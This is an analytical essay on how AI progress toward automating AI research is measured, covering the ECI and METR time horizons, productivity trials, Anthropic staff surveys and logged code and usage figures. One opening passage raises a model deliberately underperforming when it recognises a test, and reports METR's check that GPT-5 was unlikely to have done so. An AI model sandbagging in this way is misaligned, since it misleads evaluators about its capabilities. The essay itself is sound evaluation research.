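Saturation usually has the opposite effect. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly full marks, which leaves little room to show that a new model is better. Since the same few models lead on many benchmarks, several benchmarks can saturate at about the same time, and progress will then look slower than it is. METR had a related problem in May 2026, when it warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

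Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would on real work. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged, partly from an AI review of the model's reasoning, that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to have deliberately underperformed.

### How much a tenth benchmark adds

Benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

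Suppose that each score has one part that is common to all benchmarks and another part of its own, and that any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73. In an average of *n* benchmarks, the share of the variance that comes from the common part is then

0.73*n* / (1 + 0.73(*n* − 1))

The share is 73 percent for one benchmark, 96.1 percent for nine and 96.4 percent for ten, so the tenth adds only 0.3 percentage points.

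This calculation probably understates the value of the tenth benchmark. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. Among models of similar age, the correlations would be lower. But even if the correlation were 0.4, a tenth benchmark would raise the share only from 85.7 to 87.0 percent.

The common part also includes any shared error, such as the effect of training on typical test problems, so it is not the same as progress in AI research automation.

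Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation among models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second accounted for barely more variance than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts on a computer over many steps, and negative weight to vision and mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the title. The remaining components looked like noise.

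On that evidence, a dashboard with dozens of benchmarks may contain only one or two distinct signals. The true number could be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI filled in many missing model scores with estimates from similar cases, which may have made the data look more uniform.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

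For AI research automation, the difference affects whether rising programming scores indicate rising skill at choosing experiments when nobody has tested that skill. They would be good evidence of it in the deep world but weak evidence in the contingent world, where developers would have to train each skill separately. Epoch AI took the second component as slight support for the contingent view because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

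A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for. If scores on it followed the first component, that would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Such a benchmark would be a more useful tenth entry on a dashboard than another coding test.

### How the ECI is fitted

The ECI relates each score to three unknown quantities through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

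expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

On a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50 percent, one at 2.5 scores 88 percent, one at 3 scores 98 percent and one at 3.5 scores 99.8 percent. Each step is the same gain in capability, but the score rises by 38 points, then 10, then less than 2 as the benchmark saturates. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly. An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks can keep rising after the easy ones have stopped distinguishing between models.

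Ho and colleagues estimated *C*, *D* and α, which are not directly observed, by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The index now uses Epoch AI's data on 41 benchmarks. Because many models share benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with each.

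A score depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change any score. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The fit can expose an error in one benchmark but not an error that affects all of them. If training towards tests raises a model's scores on every benchmark by as much as an extra 0.3 of capability would, the program sets that model's *C* 0.3 too high, and the predicted scores match the actual ones perfectly. An error on one benchmark would instead leave a gap between its predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found such gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. They took this as weak evidence that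 companies specialise.

The ECI's sources are more mixed than those of Anthropic's AECI, since Epoch AI runs some of the tests and publishes its code. But Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work on the method, and two of its researchers were co-authors. Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

### How a time horizon is fitted

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same equation for a model's chance of completing a task:

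chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

The difference is that the ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by *t*, the time a skilled person takes to complete the task. The time horizon is *h*, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50 percent. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR timed people with relevant experience on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR lacked valid times for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80 percent of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the expert estimates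 within a factor of four.

A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI models than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold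 increases. Progress would appear to speed up as successive models crossed the flat stretch, then slow down.

The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, as the size of an IQ point does. When the ECI was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI would look like explosive growth on a plot of the time horizon in hours. People therefore need to agree on a scale before they argue about whether progress is accelerating.

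### Counting the same scores twice

A dashboard might list ten benchmark scores, an index that combines them and the yearly growth of that index. Anyone who has the past and present scores can calculate the other two, so they add no further evidence of progress, although a rise in all three can look like three separate signs. In Bayesian terms, once the scores are known, the index and its growth rate are equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

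A growth rate can still be useful to someone who has seen only the latest scores, because it summarises older ones. In that case, the dashboard should count the whole score history as a single indicator.

Converting one measure into another creates a less obvious dependence. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Their formula for converting an ECI-style capability estimate into hours helps explain what the estimate means, but the resulting time horizon adds no new evidence because it is the same index in other units. A time horizon that METR measures on its own tasks does add evidence, though the high R² suggests that it adds little about the ranking of models over several years.

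### Which errors cancel in a trend

Rates of progress have one advantage over the scores behind them, which is that they can be right even when every score is too high by the same factor. Suppose that the true time horizon doubles every six months and that METR overstates every time horizon by a factor of two. The measured time horizon is then always twice the true one, but it also doubles every six months.

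An error that grows does not cancel. If training towards tests inflates time horizons by a factor that itself grows 1.5-fold a year, the measured time horizon grows 4 × 1.5, or sixfold, each year. The measured doubling time is then

12 × log 2 / log 6 ≈ 4.6 months

Doublings per year can be added. The true growth contributes 2 a year and the growing error about 0.585, for a total of about 2.585.

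Acceleration is a ratio of two such rates, so it also matters when the inflation grows. If the inflation grew 1.5-fold a year in the recent period only, a steady six-month doubling time would look like an acceleration of 1.29. If it grew that fast in both periods, a true acceleration of 2 would appear as 1.77. For a steady six-month doubling time to look 1.9 times as fast, the inflation would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year in the recent period alone. A slow drift towards tested skills is unlikely to cause that, although a sudden change in training could account for part of such a rise.

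| Error | Effect on the time horizons or scores | Effect on the measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| All human times too long by the same factor | Too high by that factor | None |
| Human times too long mainly for the longest tasks | Too high for the best models | Too fast |
| Human times too short mainly for the hardest tasks | Too low for the best models | Too slow |
| Inflation from training towards tests, growing each year | Further off each year | Too fast |
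| Saturated benchmarks | Differences among the best models too small | Too slow |

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several of these possibilities in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as an exact number, although that number may come from only a few attempts and excludes failed ones. ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

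The time horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. Random uncertainty in the human times mattered less, widening the confidence intervals by 14 percent.

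ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, which would affect the trend. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the harder tasks would look too short, and recent models' time horizons would be too low relative to those of older models. If, for example, recorded times rose only as the 0.9 power of the correct times, a true doubling time of 6 months would be measured as 6.7 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this bias exists.

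The reanalysis is good evidence that errors in the human times don't create the trend. It is less relevant to contamination or training towards tests, which would instead change the record of which tasks the models completed.

A stable long-run doubling time also gives weaker support to claims about the past year. METR's March analysis found that noise in the human times tends to inflate the time horizons of the most capable models. The correct values might be 30 percent lower, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. If only the latest model's time horizon needs to be reduced, by 30 percent, and the measured doubling time is 6 months, the corrected doubling time would be about 6.4 months over four years of data. It would be about 8.1 months over one year, which is closer to the window used to estimate recent acceleration.

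### METR's November 2026 update

In a capability update on 20 November, METR tried to get past the limits of its old tasks by adding ones that it estimated would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics.

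Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot of time horizons. If the measured horizons were inflated by a factor that grew 1.5-fold a year, the true doubling time would be about five months, which is still very fast. Such an error matters more for comparisons between periods than for the conclusion that models are improving quickly.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, where the results were less impressive. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

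Tasks that require judgement and have no automatic check add more to a dashboard than another set of coding problems would, because they share fewer faults with the other indicators. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on them. AI models' weaker results on these tasks may reflect training that favoured checkable problems, or judgement may be harder for the models. Either way, an analyst who had only the results on checkable tasks could have overestimated how much of a researcher's work the models could do.

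### Naam's case against acceleration

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that benchmark progress has led people to expect too much. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. The dispute is about whether the gains would compound in a self-sustaining feedback loop.

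Naam argues that real research is harder than the tasks in benchmarks, and that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. Naam also argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the measurements, and calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But Naam also wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and called for better data.

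Some of this fits the evidence on benchmarks well. If tests favour problems with checkable answers, high scores will overstate what models add to research. But METR's November report on Anthropic found that the company's AECI scores had been growing about twice as fast as before, which makes the claim that there was no acceleration harder to maintain.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the data included models that Anthropic used internally. From public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise the same. Mowshowitz had always doubted that reading but considered it valid until the data included the internal models. The disagreement therefore depends largely on models that outsiders can't test.

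In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress on their own, because capabilities also depend on computing power. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speedup has to be the square of that figure, or between four and nine. Cotra then raised the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

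That tenfold speedup should not go on a dashboard as a separate indicator. Cotra derived it from the AECI trend, so it contains any error in that trend. She also squared the improvement in methods, which makes the error larger. If that improvement is 20 percent too high, the labour speedup is 44 percent too high. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz also relied on the published version. Their agreement shows that two informed readers drew similar conclusions from the same report, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence.

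The faster pace doesn't settle whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the report makes the first stage look much stronger than before, the second stronger, and the third a little stronger. The second looks stronger because progress roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

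Davidson adds that a sceptic can't dismiss all three. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI labour was the cause has to believe that research effort produces bigger gains than people thought, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson concludes that whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could go either way", so Naam could be right about the loop. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

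## Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Benchmarks measure what models can do in a test, so to find out whether the models speed up real research, AI companies often ask the staff who do it. Staff use the models on their own projects, including models that outsiders can't test, so they see successes and failures that no benchmark covers. But to estimate a speedup, they have to compare the time they observed a job take with the time they imagine it would have taken without AI.

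### How a speedup survey works

From February to April 2026, METR ran one of the most detailed surveys. Its 349 respondents were mostly academics, PhD students, software engineers and researchers. The survey included one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or its leaders would find valuable. For example, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

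Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is 4 hours instead of 120. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without it, so the person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But hardly anyone would have spent three weeks building that website by hand, and it may be worth very little. If most respondents interpret a speed question this way, most of their answers will overstate how much AI adds to research.

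Surveying more people doesn't remove an error that all the answers share. Suppose each answer is off by a typical factor of 2 for reasons specific to the respondent, and all the answers also share an error with a typical factor of 1.4. The geometric mean of 16 answers is then off by a typical factor of 1.46. With 130 answers the factor falls to 1.41, and it stays above 1.40 however many people answer. The 16 answers carry as much information as about four independent ones, and the 130 answers as much as about five, by the formula for the effective number of indicators.

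Checking answers against each other doesn't reveal an error they share. METR removed 10 of its original 359 respondents, mostly for contradictory or impossible answers, and found that the remaining answers about value were moderately correlated. But a person with one mistaken belief about AI can express it consistently in three different forms. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR had outside evidence on two of them, whose public work it could see, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

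The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger views on AI than the rest. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

### The 2025 randomised trial

The best evidence on the size of the shared error comes from a trial of tools that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks that took two hours on average. The tasks came from large open-source projects on which the developers had an average of five years' experience.

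The developers listed their tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose another tool or none. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes after code review. Because the draw was random, the times for tasks where AI was not allowed show roughly how long the other tasks would have taken without it.

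The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. AI had actually increased their time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. On these averages, they believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

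The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and so were outside experts. Becker and colleagues asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economics experts predicted a time saving of 39 percent and the machine learning experts 38 percent. People with no employer in common can therefore share this kind of error.

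The team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was unwritten. The tools were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help on smaller or less familiar projects, and that later models might help even on these. The 19 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what the study measured still matters because companies continue to rely on the same kind of self-report.

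### Why METR redesigned its follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable and that it was changing the design. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new ones took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

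METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, mainly because the people who expected most from AI had declined to take part. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

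Suppose AI saves 20 percent of the time on seven of ten tasks and 80 percent on the other three, and all ten would take equally long by hand. The average saving is 38 percent. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 20 percent.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Some who joined had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Others didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

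METR suggested shorter experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would prevent some of the selection by task, but even more people might refuse to take part.

These faults in trials mostly make AI look less useful than it is, whereas the faults in surveys mostly make it look more useful. A survey and a trial are therefore a better pair of indicators than two surveys. But trials become harder to run as people come to depend on AI.

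METR has also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers work that seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimates that they did these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The range is only a soft upper bound on the real gain, since people give AI the tasks on which it saves the most time, and doing those tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

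### The survey of 16 Anthropic staff

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in its safety policy. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. It also called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

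The first answers were more divided. Eleven people thought replacement was unlikely, three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to, because several of them had also said things that didn't fit those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

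METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in this survey. One of the most serious is that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met it. Their agreement wouldn't have made the chance any smaller, because they were all judging the same model. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 percent" or letting people write in any percentage.

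The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. The title named the stricter safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the first line described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought staff might take these as hints to give a low answer.

METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, though it saw only summaries of them. But Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied more risk, so the number of such answers could only stay the same or fall. Some of the other eleven people may also have misread the question.

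One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic's risk report nevertheless stated that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

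Anthropic had evidence from months of public use only because it had released the model. It did not release the next one, Mythos Preview, to the public, so its staff's views mattered more. The Mythos Preview system card describes a similar survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, though it suspected that talking to them would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on its experience using the model in everyday work.

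The first answers were five of 16 (31 percent) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28 percent) for Mythos Preview. The increase in the reported results, from none of 16 to five of 18, comes entirely from the follow-up. The samples are also too small to show whether staff saw much difference between the models.

### The poll of 130 Anthropic researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. The comparison covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the website. But respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which some of them hadn't done for a long time. One employee quoted in Anthropic's account had written no code by hand for about five months.

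Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It suspected that many respondents hadn't thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant, and it cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate the effect of AI.

The fourfold figure first appeared in the Mythos Preview system card, which gave few details of the poll. Redwood Research complained that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. A fourfold uplift might mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might instead mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because people have to coordinate. Or it might mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Redwood's best guess for the first of these was about 1.55, and it thought reasonably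 well-informed Anthropic staff who had considered the question would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Redwood Research also gives a formula for what such a speedup would do to AI progress. If *L* is how many times faster employees can do everything, then

pace of AI progress = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

The second term is the one-third of AI progress that the essay attributes to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With *L* at 4, the formula gives the 1.75 mentioned earlier, but with *L* at 1.55, progress is only about 1.18 times as fast. The estimated acceleration could therefore be large or modest, depending on what one survey question means.

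The exponent is uncertain too. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range a true fourfold speedup would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Under its central formula, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40. If a later poll gave a median of 6, progress would have doubled according to Redwood's formula but not according to Anthropic's estimate, even if both organizations trusted the poll.

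Nobody knows whether the 2025 trial's overstatement factor of 1.5 applies to the fourfold figure, which came from different people using much better models and answering a question about output instead of time. If it does, the corrected figure is about 2.7 (4 divided by 1.5).

The corrections to these estimates also depend largely on one source, METR's trial of 16 developers. Anthropic cited METR's research as a reason to discount its own poll, METR cited its trials as a reason to distrust the 16-person survey, and METR's staff may have lowered their answers in its 2026 survey because they knew the trial results. METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

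### Errors in opposite directions

The designs of Anthropic's two surveys probably pushed their results in opposite directions.

| | Survey of 16 staff | Poll of 130 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Question | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | How much more do you produce than you would without AI? |
| Respondents | Technical staff in a range of roles, not only heavy users | Employees from across the research teams |
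| Main result | None of 16 said yes, after follow-up | Median of about 4 times |
| Likely cause of error | Wording, a lowest answer of "below 50%" and one-sided follow-up | Difficulty of imagining work without AI, and unclear definition of output |
| Effect of the error | Model seems less able to replace people | Model seems more helpful to people |

The surveys measured different things, so their errors don't cancel. A model could make researchers much more productive without being able to replace any of them. The 16 people in the first survey also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Anthropic reports answers from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive with a model that they did not expect to replace an entry-level colleague.

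Both results may be accurate enough for their own questions, but they support different messages. Someone could cite the 16 to show that a dangerous threshold is still some way off, or the 130 to show how useful the models are. A dashboard that included both would need to list them as answers to separate questions.

Although the two surveys had different designs, their respondents worked for the same company, used models from the same family, and were likely to hear the same internal stories of success and failure. If staff in general were too impressed by the models, that would have raised the answers in both surveys, however the questions were worded.

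Joining such results into a trend is also risky. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that 132 engineers and researchers had estimated an average productivity gain of 50 percent in August 2025. Adding the later surveys gives a series of 1.5, 2 and 4 times in about seven months. Some of that increase is probably real, because the models improved, but the questions and respondents also changed. Anthropic said that the estimates for Opus 4.6 were lower than in some earlier surveys partly because the earlier ones had focused on the heaviest users.

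### When one person answers several questions

Researchers in psychology and public administration have long studied a related problem called common-method or common-source bias. When the same person answers two questions, something about that person or the questionnaire can affect both answers and make them seem related. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviews possible causes, including people's wish to seem consistent or make a good impression, their mood, and the order of the questions. It cites earlier research that attributed about a quarter of the variance in a typical measure to systematic errors of this sort. If one such influence accounted for a quarter of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated answers, those answers would have a correlation of 0.25.

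In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff who used Claude for more of their work also reported larger productivity gains. Heavy use may well make people more productive, but enthusiasts might also give high answers to both questions. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledged that its employees might have exaggerated the benefits of its product. It also thought that people with strong opinions about Claude might have been more likely to respond.

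*Subjective Organizational Performance and Measurement Error* (Meier and O'Toole, 2013) compared school managers' ratings of their own organisations with records of performance. Some management practices seemed to be related to good results in the managers' ratings, but the records did not support the connection.

George and Pandey (2017) replied to this criticism in *We Know the Yin—But Where Is the Yang?* They argue that critics have exaggerated common-source bias and relied on selective evidence. Researchers sometimes want to know about perceptions, which only respondents can report, and official records have errors of their own.

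Self-reports suit many of the questions that companies ask their staff, because only engineers can say which tasks they would trust to AI or whether they still enjoy the job. Self-reports work less well for a speedup, which has a true value that respondents can't observe directly. For speedups, the 2025 trial is a better guide than the general debate about self-reports, because it measured the error in people's estimates as well as the relation between them.

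### What better surveys could fix

METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to prioritize surveying managers or people who study productivity, rather than individual engineers and researchers. Managers may see more of what a team achieves, though they might have heard the same optimistic accounts as their staff. Redwood Research would prefer a third party to run the surveys, with the same questions at every company. An outsider could word the questions neutrally and publish the full range of answers, but staff would still supply those answers, so any optimism they shared would remain.

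Asking the same people the same question every few months would give a better trend, because a constant overstatement would cancel, as it does with benchmark scores. METR's survey doesn't yet do this. Its respondents gave all three of their answers in 2026, estimating a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecasting 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure matches what developers in its trial had expected. This suggests that people describe their experience consistently, but the developers in that trial were actually slower with AI.

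METR has also proposed asking people how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. A real offer would give people a reason to think harder about their answer. If enough people accepted, it would also provide some of the missing evidence on how they work without AI.

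## Usage and code figures, and AI models as graders

AI companies also keep logs of what their staff and models do, such as how much code they add and how long AI agents run. Logs avoid the main weakness of staff surveys, which is their reliance on people's memory of working without AI. But someone still has to judge how much of the logged activity was useful, and the companies often leave that judgment to AI models, including their own.

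### Anthropic's code figures

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80 percent figure covers only code that reaches production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80 percent conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and because automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines.

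The other headline figure, eight times as much merged code per engineer, is an average, so it may not describe the typical engineer. Anthropic divides total output by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months. The average would rise if people who rarely code stopped altogether, even if nobody worked faster, and would probably fall if sales staff started building small tools with Claude. Anthropic also gives two baselines, 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then climbed, so the choice of baseline changes how much output "eight times" represents.

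Both figures come from the same count of merged lines, and together they leave some of those lines unexplained. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the 800, 160 lines remain, which is 60 percent more than the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more code by hand than they did before Claude Code existed. More likely, either Claude's true share is higher (it would have to be at least 87.5 percent for people to be writing no more than before) or automatic tools produced much of the rest.

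### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's research organisation. By mid-August, the organisation's coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

The figure is less dramatic than it sounds. An agent running around the clock logs three eight-hour workdays every day, so 3.1 is roughly what would result if each person kept one agent running continuously. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, points out that the figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. Runtime goes up when an agent is slow or stuck, and a faster model doing the same work would bring it down.

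The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges outside customers, so a price cut would lower the figures even if usage stayed the same. The figures count every member of the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The logs omit some agent use.

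In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power also grew significantly. More chips would let people run more experiments even without AI help. AI help may also make experiments easier to run, leading people to run small ones they would once have skipped.

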